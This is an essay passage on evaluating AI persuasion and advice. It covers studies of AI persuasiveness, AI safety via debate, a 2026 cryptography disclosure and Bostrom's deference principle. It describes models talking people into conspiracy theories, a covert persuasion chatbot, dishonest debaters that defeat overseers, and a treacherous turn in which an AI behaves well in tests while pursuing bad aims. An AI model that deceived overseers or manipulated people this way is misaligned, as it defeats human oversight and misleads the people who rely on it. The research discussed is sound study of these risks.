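People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so their unaided choice had a ratio of 70.2/29.8, or about 2.4. Agreeing with Claude after hearing its case was therefore slightly weaker evidence than a choice made alone. Rejecting Claude's answer was stronger evidence, with a ratio of 54.3/11.4, or 4.8, against that answer. The study's separate accuracy figures give lower ratios, 1.8 for agreeing and 3.1 for rejecting, but the same pattern.

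Many of the questions were about trivia, where people often know something that helps them resist a wrong answer. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would presumably follow Claude about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so her ratio would be close to 1.

Over ten questions, the quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude towards wrong answers but not significantly less likely to follow it towards right ones. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They had caught Claude in an error and begun to track its reliability, which is only possible on questions where the judge can sometimes tell who is right.

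### AI against debate champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet against much stronger human opponents. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

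The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
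|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average. Forty-three of the debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They improved slightly, though possibly by chance, and were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

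In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems were more persuasive mostly because they wrote more, and faster. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. How fast a source can produce claims has nothing to do with whether its conclusion is true, so much of the extra conviction the AI produced was not evidence that it was right. A judge can partly protect herself by asking for one argument at a time and taking a break before she decides.

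Time also helps. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during everyday use. They built a chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other versions behaved normally, but at the end some of their users had a single, openly persuasive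 conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, these effects would have corresponded to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Even among users who saw a mention, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The mentions were short and the chatbot had instructions to be subtle, so a company willing to be more aggressive might have a larger effect. But its chatbot would also be easier to catch, since users of the covert version already found it slightly more biased and were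 less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about elections, but much less so for someone deciding whether to accept a claim. She raises the subject herself and asks for the arguments, so she is in the position of the people whose opinions moved by 21 points.

### Whether the persuasive claims were true

Policy opinions are partly about values, so a change of opinion is not in itself a mistake, but the factual claims behind it can be checked. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 claims that 19 AI models made to nearly 77,000 people. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims accurate.

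The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence was the best way to make them persuasive, but only 62% of the claims made by a version of GPT-4o were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since when the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The models were probably running out of accurate facts and using false ones instead. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

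In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's impression that the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

For conspiracy theories, it is usually clear which side is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and then had an AI argue for it or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. Belief changed as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100:

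| AI system | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When not told to be accurate, the AI systems were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories and argued against them. A very large change of mind was some evidence that the AI had argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, a ratio of about 2.3.

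Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Some effect remained, because a source can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to mention. A judge who finds every fact in an argument correct still has to ask what the source left out.

### When obscurity impresses

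An argument can also impress people because they do not understand it. In *The Guru Effect*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber tries to explain why readers often think a text is profound when they have failed to understand it. In his account, a reader who trusts an author assumes that an obscure passage must mean something worth the effort, and sees its difficulty as a sign of depth. Other readers take this reader's admiration as a further reason to admire the author, so the author's reputation can grow even if nobody has understood the work.

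Trust in an author can be a good reason to keep reading a difficult text. But the difficulty should not raise the judge's opinion of the text, since nonsense is at least as hard to understand as a deep idea.

In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues asked students to rate how profound they found sentences that a computer had assembled at random from impressive words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was 2.6 on a scale where 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 meant "fairly profound". About a quarter of the students averaged 3 or more. This shows that people find depth in nonsense. It doesn't show that obscurity was the cause, because the students had no clear version of the same thought to compare. Later experiments came closer to testing Sperber's idea. Vukašin Gligorić and Ana Vilotijević reported in 2020 that people found such sentences more profound when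 the sentences were attributed to a famous person.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, changed only one thing. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research summaries, one about food sharing and the other about job seekers with criminal records. To one of them, chosen at random, he added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense there, but it raised the rating by an average of 4.7 points out of 100:

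| Field of degree | People | Effect of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The overall effect is small, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The 16 medical graduates are too few to show anything, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The pattern makes sense, though, since people who could read the equation were not impressed by it.

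Research on a similar effect, that of technical trappings, has had mixed results. Deena Weisberg and her colleagues found in 2008 that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of behaviour more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists, and other teams have replicated this result. But when Robert Michael and his colleagues tried in 2013 to replicate a related claim, that a picture of a brain makes an article more convincing, they found little or no effect in ten experiments with almost 2,000 people. Obscurity can even backfire, since Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that needlessly long words made readers think an author less intelligent. So technical trappings sometimes raise belief a little, mostly among people who cannot assess them, but much less than a fluent argument full of claims does.

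### Refusing to be argued into things

In 2013 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Alexander found the books convincing, then the rebuttals equally so, and then Velikovsky's replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones on such subjects, and that he should ignore the arguments and keep his original opinion. He called this policy *epistemic learned helplessness*. It is the right response when the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that he would be as likely to find the argument convincing if the claim were false as if it were true, because being convinced is then no evidence for the claim.

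It can be reasonable to lose an argument and not change one's mind. Someone who can't find the flaw in an argument for handing over her savings should still keep them, because she couldn't find the flaw in a skilled swindler's argument either.

The obvious objection to Alexander's policy is that many true conclusions were surprising when people first argued for them. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, and doctors who dismissed the idea kept giving their patients less effective treatment for years. If everyone had followed Alexander's policy, nobody would have tested the idea. He partly accepts this, and in medicine he is happy to let specialists take strange ideas seriously and to wait for trials and reviews to show which are right. That works when specialists can assess the argument, but not when it comes from an AI system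 that can out-argue them too.

The policy also protects false beliefs. A participant in Costello's experiments who ignored every argument could not have been talked into a conspiracy theory or out of one. Whether this leaves her better off depends on how often the AI systems she meets argue for the truth.

I think the policy is sound for deciding what to believe but too strict for deciding what to do. An argument she cannot assess may still be a good reason to run a cheap test or ask an independent expert. Marshall and Warren's colleagues did not have to believe them to give some patients antibiotics in a trial. Before taking an expensive or irreversible step, she should wait for evidence other than the argument.

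### Two able systems before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different remedy in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two equally able AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which one told the truth. Each tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors and omissions. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

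Suppose, for example, that a judge wants the total of a million numbers but has time for only a few additions. One system states a total and the other disputes it. The first must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must also be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The first system must then split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. An honest system can defend every subtotal it gives, but one that starts with a false total always ends up misstating a number in the list.

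Irving and his co-authors stated the general result in terms of computational complexity. A judge who can do a moderate amount of computing can solve the problems in a class called P by herself. With one adviser, who may be lying, she can confirm answers to problems in NP, because a correct answer comes with a short proof that she can check. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. One example of a problem in PSPACE is working out who would win a board game with a limited number of moves. If there are 10 possible moves at each of 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ possible games, but the judge only has to watch the debaters play one.

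The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes on the last, simple question. Only experiments can show whether debate helps real judges.

### What the experiments found

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) included a toy experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters had chosen them. Alicia Parrish and her colleagues ran early trials with people in 2022 and found that short debates did not help them answer hard questions about a text.

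In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and his colleagues had AI models read a story that the judge could not see and argue for different answers to a question about it. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. Weaker AI models, acting as judges, improved from 48% to 76%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and use the one that another AI model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, whereas one would fear that a more persuasive AI arguing alone would make them less accurate.

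If each answer is equally likely at first, a verdict from a judge who is right 88% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 88/12, or about 7. Being convinced was much weaker evidence in Liu's quiz, though the tasks were different. Even a ratio of 7 is not enough to make a very surprising claim likely. A claim that started at 1% would rise to only about 7% after winning such a debate.

The debaters in Khan's experiment could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable facts as well as both sides' arguments. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. They also did better with debate than unaided when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. When the debaters'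 only advantage was greater ability, as in mathematics, the results were mixed. These mixed results are more worrying, because a judge facing a more capable debater usually lacks ability as well as information.

More recent results are similar. In 2025 Salman Rahman and his colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges who heard two AI systems debate were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard a single system. In the same year, Joshua Engels and his colleagues estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones. When the stronger system was 400 Elo points ahead, the overseer succeeded only about 52% of the time in debate, and 9–14% of the time in three other kinds of oversight.

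The conspiracy experiments of 2026 also came close to testing debate, because a second AI conversation corrected the false claims people had just heard. In the first experiment, the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, and after the correction belief in it was 5.8 points lower than at the start. In the fourth, the AI argued against a theory, and most people's new doubts remained after the correction. Hearing the other side therefore favoured the truth, even though a single AI had been about equally persuasive in both directions. But the researchers told people that the first AI had misled them, and a judge in a real debate would not know which side was misleading.

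### When a false case is as easy to defend as a true one

Debate depends on the honest side being able to find the error in the other side's argument. In 2020, after watching people debate physics problems, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest one knows the conclusion is wrong but not which step fails. If there are 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. She could instead rule against any long argument whose opponent insists that it contains an error, but then a dishonest debater could defeat every long true argument by insisting that it contains one too.

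False cases are also easy to defend when the judge still cannot assess the last step. The dispute over Mochizuki's proof narrowed to a single corollary, as a good debate should, but most outsiders could not assess the corollary any better than the whole proof. Time limits favour the liar too, because a false claim can take one sentence to state and a page to refute. And if both debaters come from the same company or learned from the same data, they may share a mistake that neither will raise.

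In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial answer to the problem of hidden errors. One system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the false one. They proved that an honest debater can then win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof requires that small errors in these estimates do not change the answer, which rules out some long arguments in which every step is essential. An argument with 1,000 independent steps has a 90% chance of being right if each step has a 99.99% chance, but only a 37% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance. Mathematicians can avoid the problem by writing an argument in Lean, whose kernel checks every step, but few arguments about medicine, economics or war can be written that way.

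## The December 2026 cryptography warning: a claim whose grounds are withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and shows who sent them, so the claim concerned almost everyone who uses the internet. The companies deliberately gave no reasons to support it. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

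They also said that the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect the *post-quantum* standards, newer algorithms that cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

### What reporters and experts pieced together

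The US government had already warned the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged the operators of sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It said the AI companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

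Press reports suggest how both could be true. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* story, based on two people familiar with the matter, that RSA-2048 had not been broken. On 7 December the *New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, which is, with RSA, one of the two main systems that protect today's web traffic. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that an attacker would not need a quantum computer. The companies did not confirm the report and only pointed to their joint statement, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞*.

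In elliptic-curve cryptography, a user's private key is a secret number, from which a computer can quickly calculate a public key. Recovering the private key from the public key is extremely slow. For the common 256-bit curves, the best published method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new method needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps, it would be 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But a machine that took a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. Nobody has published the real number of steps, which could be anywhere from harmless to disastrous.

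Unrelated papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November added to the confusion. They were about lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. When the companies said that "these findings" left the new standards unaffected, they meant only the findings they were withholding.

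### What the evidence is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the same kind of weakness, but their reports may not be independent evidence. The companies issued a joint statement, and the press reports differ from it slightly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026), Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. If OpenAI's researchers had heard about Anthropic's discovery, they would have known where to look.

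Such a hint would not make a false attack work, so OpenAI's result is good evidence that the weakness is real, with or without a hint. Whether there was a hint matters more for guessing how soon somebody else will find the weakness, because two unprompted discoveries within weeks of each other would suggest that a third could come soon. The exact dates, and who knew what by then, would help an outsider judge this, but the companies are keeping the dates secret too.

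The clearest confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. His confirmation is strong evidence if British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves, but if they relied on the NSA's assessment, it adds almost nothing to what the NSA had said.

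Other endorsements trace back to the same disclosures. Eight technology companies backed the government's advice, but two of them were Anthropic and OpenAI. The head of another, Cloudflare's Matthew Prince, said that his company had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The American agencies consulted the AI companies when making their own assessment. The agencies presumably have the expertise to catch a mistake, but their assessment is not fully independent of the companies' claims.

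Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, reached his conclusion differently. From which algorithms the NSA wanted to replace most urgently, he inferred that the 256-bit elliptic curves were probably the problem. He also reasoned that the attack probably worked on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would hardly be a significant threat without better quantum computers, and nobody had announced any. The *New York Times* report days later fits both inferences. This agreement is stronger evidence than another executive's endorsement, although Valsorda still relied on the NSA's choice of algorithms.

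We can infer little from the silence of most academic cryptographers. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so the experts who are free to speak are mostly those who have not seen the evidence.

The companies' decision to move their own systems early is better evidence than what they say, because moving takes money and effort. It suggests that they take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how serious the problem is, since they also had other reasons to move, including the government's advice and progress towards quantum computers.

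Both companies were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). They had a reason to exaggerate the discovery, because finding something that had eluded human cryptographers for decades is excellent advertising for a model. They also had a reason to play down the danger, because investors and governments might punish a company whose models threatened online banking. An outsider should therefore discount the companies' reassurances as well as their claims about the discovery.

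Inventing a weakness would have been very risky, however, because the companies had reported it to an agency that employs many codebreakers. Anthropic also has a relevant track record. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could publish the details.

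An outsider should think it very likely that the weakness is real, but she has much less reason to be confident about how long it will take anyone to exploit it.

### Proving an ability without revealing it

A source can sometimes prove that it has a secret method by using it on problems that other people choose. In a 1535 contest, Antonio Maria Fior set his rival, the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia, 30 problems that required solving cubic equations. Tartaglia solved all of them and kept his method secret for years.

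Cryptographers can run a similar contest. Outsiders create a new private key, publish only the matching public key, and ask the company to sign a sentence of their choice. Anyone can check the signature in a fraction of a second, and the chance of guessing a valid one is negligible. One valid signature would prove that the company can forge them, unless somebody had leaked the private key. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone with the code can check that the attack on HAWK recovers keys and signs chosen messages. A modest speed-up like the AES result is much harder to verify.

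Bitcoin is an unplanned contest of this kind, since its signatures also rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Tsai quotes a report that the owners of four wallets from the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins, worth about $2.2 million at that week's price, to safer addresses after the NSA's warning. Many old wallets have visible public keys, and anyone who could work out the private keys could empty them. If thieves began emptying them, outsiders would know that the attack was practical. The absence of thefts is weaker evidence that it is not, because an intelligence agency with such an attack would prefer to use it quietly.

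If the attack still needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, nobody can demonstrate it on a full-sized key, but the companies could try a smaller one. Breaking a key on a 160-bit curve takes about 2⁸⁰ steps by the old method, or 38 years at a million billion steps per second. Doing it in a week would be strong evidence of a better method, though judges would still have to estimate how that method performs on larger curves.

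A source that cannot reveal even the answer to a challenge can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the judge that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cited to defend their research, invented the idea with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s.

In one simple version, the source wants to prove that it knows a secret number s. Everyone knows a large number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and the remainder v that s² leaves when divided by n. In the example below, n is 77, s is 10 and v is 23, because 100 leaves remainder 23. Each round has three steps:

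1. The source picks a random number r and sends the remainder of r². If r is 5, it sends 25.
2. The judge tosses a coin. On heads she asks for r, and on tails she asks for the remainder of r × s.
3. She squares the answer. On heads she should get the number the source sent. On tails she should get that number times v, again keeping only the remainder. Here the answer to tails is 50. Both 50² and 25 × 23 leave remainder 36, so the answer passes.

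A cheat who does not know s can prepare for heads by picking r honestly, or for tails by choosing his answer first and working out which number to send. He cannot prepare for both, because anyone who knew both answers could divide one by the other and obtain s. He therefore passes each round with probability 1/2, and all of 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. With a number as small as 77 he could find s by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

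The judge learns nothing about s, because she sees either a random number or s disguised by that number. She could have faked a record of the whole exchange by choosing each coin toss in advance, so the record would not convince anyone else. A British official could run this protocol and be certain of the result, but the public would still have to take the official's word for it. Cryptographers have designed other versions that anyone can check, in which a public calculation replaces the coin.

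Google researchers designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to attack Bitcoin's elliptic curve. In March 2026, they published a zero-knowledge proof that the design existed, without releasing the design.

Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted to hide which algorithm was weak. Zero-knowledge proofs can help with that too. If outsiders published ten challenge keys for ten different systems, a company could prove that it had found at least one of the private keys without revealing which. This would work only if the company could break a full-sized key.

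No test of this kind could support the announcement's claim that there is no immediate threat. A company can prove that it can break a code by passing such a test, but failing one wouldn't prove that it can't, since it could fail on purpose. The public has to rely on testimony for this claim.

### When a warning is worth acting on

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. This advice is consistent, because a business can plan as if a warning were true without believing it.

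A simple rule says when it should. Let p be the probability that acting will prevent a loss, L the size of the loss and C the cost of acting. On average, acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C

Suppose a business must change its encryption eventually. Hurrying would cost an extra $100,000, and an attack before the planned date would cost $5 million. The loss L is fifty times the cost C, so hurrying is worthwhile if p, the probability of such an attack, is above 2%. If p were just above 2%, the alarm would be false about 49 times out of 50, and the business would still be right to hurry.

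However, p is lower than the probability that the warning is true, because the weakness must also become usable before the business would have switched anyway, and somebody must then use it against that business. If those chances are 95%, 20% and 5%, p is just under 1%, so a small business can keep to its original schedule. A bank that is a more likely target might put the last figure at 50%, which would make its p 9.5%, so it should switch sooner.

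C can also be larger than it looks. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down. If hurrying brought a 5% chance of a $2 million outage, it would add $100,000 to the expected cost and raise the threshold from 2% to 4%. The NSA's first recommended step, listing the systems that use the old algorithms, carries almost no such risk and makes a later switch faster.

Organisations that must keep data secret for many years have less time than others to change their encryption. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Changing the encryption later will not protect a medical record that somebody has already copied.

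### Pascal's mugging

The rule has a well-known problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named *Pascal's mugging* in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later turned into a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in a quadrillion, so the mugger offers something worth ten quadrillion wallets. The expected reward is now worth ten wallets, so under the rule Pascal should hand over his wallet. However small a probability Pascal gives, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to offset it.

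One reply is that the probability should shrink as the promise grows, since a liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one. To block the mugging, the probability must shrink at least as fast as the reward grows. Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect this when the stakes are other people's lives. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so a stranger's claim that you are one of them starts out extremely improbable. But his argument does not cover a mugger who promises Pascal himself an extremely long and happy life.

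Others put a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be, so the mugger runs out of larger rewards to offer. But close to the limit, saving a billion more lives would then hardly matter.

A third group would ignore very small probabilities altogether. The Comte de Buffon suggested in 1777 that people should treat a chance of one in 10,000 as zero. He thought a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within the day, and such a man does not worry about it. Most people live this way, but it can go wrong when small risks add up. Someone who faced 1,000 separate dangers, each with a chance of one in 20,000, would ignore every one of them and have about a 5% chance of disaster.

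Paying also might not make the reward more likely, since another stranger might offer just as much to someone who keeps his wallet. This would remove the reason to pay only if the two possibilities balanced almost exactly, because with a large enough reward, even a tiny difference between them would decide whether to pay.

Philosophers have not agreed on an answer, but a business deciding what to do about its encryption does not need one. Its probabilities are around 1% or 10%, not one in a quadrillion. The mugging works only because Pascal lets the mugger choose L, whereas a business can estimate L from its own accounts. Businesses could have made a milder version of Pascal's mistake in the week of the warning by basing L on online speculation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that people online speculated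 that banks and much of the internet might be vulnerable within days or weeks.

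## Plans from a superintelligent adviser: advice that cannot be tested in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their reasons for the cryptography warning, though experts could have understood them. An adviser far more intelligent than people might be unable to explain its reasons to anyone. No such adviser exists yet, so the example here is invented.

Suppose a country's harvests have been falling for years, and its government asks an AI adviser what to do. The adviser has outperformed people in every field where anyone has tested it, including farming. It proposes a 20-year reform that it predicts will double harvests. Farmers would switch to new crops, a third of the farmland would return to forest, and in the third year the government would release an engineered soil microbe that spreads by itself. Officials could undo the other measures at some cost, but nobody could recall the microbe.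 When officials ask why the plan needs the microbe, the adviser answers that the reason involves how thousands of soil organisms affect each other, and that it cannot fully explain it in terms humans would understand.

### The case for deferring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a *principle of epistemic deference* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It holds that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion "whenever feasible", because its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics.

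The principle is hard to reject if the adviser is as good as it seems. Officials may worry that the microbe will harm trees, but the adviser knows more about trees than they do and has presumably considered this. Carrying out only half the plan is not a safe compromise, because it may be worse than doing nothing, just as half a bridge is worse than no bridge. Refusing the plan is also risky, because harvests are falling and the officials would be trusting their own judgment over that of a better judge.

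Bostrom applied the principle to values as well. He suggested that people may be confused about what they want or what is right, and that a superintelligence might understand these questions more clearly. On this view, the government should let the adviser help choose the reform's goal as well as the means.

However, the principle is about what the adviser believes, and the officials know only what it says. Bostrom himself argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also described a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system with bad aims behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue them openly. Before deferring to the adviser, the officials therefore need evidence that its aims are good, as well as evidence of its ability.

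This condition matters more as the adviser becomes more capable. Suppose a failed reform would do ten times as much harm as a successful one would do good. The government should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the plan is 99% likely to succeed when the adviser's aims are good and certain to fail when they are bad, officials must be about 92% sure that its aims are good. Even if the adviser never made mistakes, they would still have to be about 91% sure.

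### When nothing counts as evidence

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher compares Bostrom's worry about the treacherous turn with an argument about God. Some philosophers think that pointless suffering is evidence against God's existence. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. *Sceptical theists* reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so the fact that suffering seems pointless to people does not show that it is.

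Danaher thinks that Bostrom rejects a similar inference in the opposite direction. Someone might conclude that an AI system is safe because it seemed safe in many tests. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent system could be pursuing a longer-term plan than its testers can follow.

Before the reform, the government cannot be sure that a seemingly trustworthy adviser is trustworthy. If crops then fail in the fourth year, the adviser's supporters can say that the failure serves a purpose only the adviser understands. An official who accepted both points could learn nothing about the plan by watching it.

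Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree should obviously help. But if she believes that any suffering may serve a greater good beyond her understanding, she cannot tell whether helping would do more harm than good. Officials who reasoned this way about the adviser's reform would not know whether to stop it during a famine.

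Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. One is that Bostrom's suspicion is absurd, because it would require people to wonder whether a self-driving car was already hiding its intelligence. The other is that the suspicion is justified, in which case people should worry even more than Bostrom does and stop developing AI.

Apparent harm can be evidence against a plan even if the adviser's reasons may be beyond us. A good plan might cause a crop failure, but it may still be less likely to cause one than a bad plan. If one in ten good plans and half of bad plans would lead to a crop failure in the fourth year, such a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/5. Officials who were 90% confident that the plan was good should then lower their confidence to 64%.

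The officials can also ask the adviser what harm to expect, which nobody can do with God in Rowe's example. A surgeon who warns of a week of pain loses no credibility when the pain comes. Similarly, a crop failure that the adviser had predicted would hardly count against the plan. A failure it did not predict would count more heavily against the adviser than against a human planner, because people trusted the adviser to see further. However, the warnings need dates and amounts, or the adviser could protect itself by listing everything that might go wrong.

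The doubt about apparent safety is harder to remove. Danaher likens it to David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, a doubt everyone rightly ignores in daily life. But unlike the sun, an adviser with bad aims would have good reason to behave well in tests, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cut emissions when tested. The officials should therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on the adviser's behaviour, for example by having researchers study its inner workings, although Bostrom warned that a clever enough system might prepare for that too.

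### Options that do not fit human concepts

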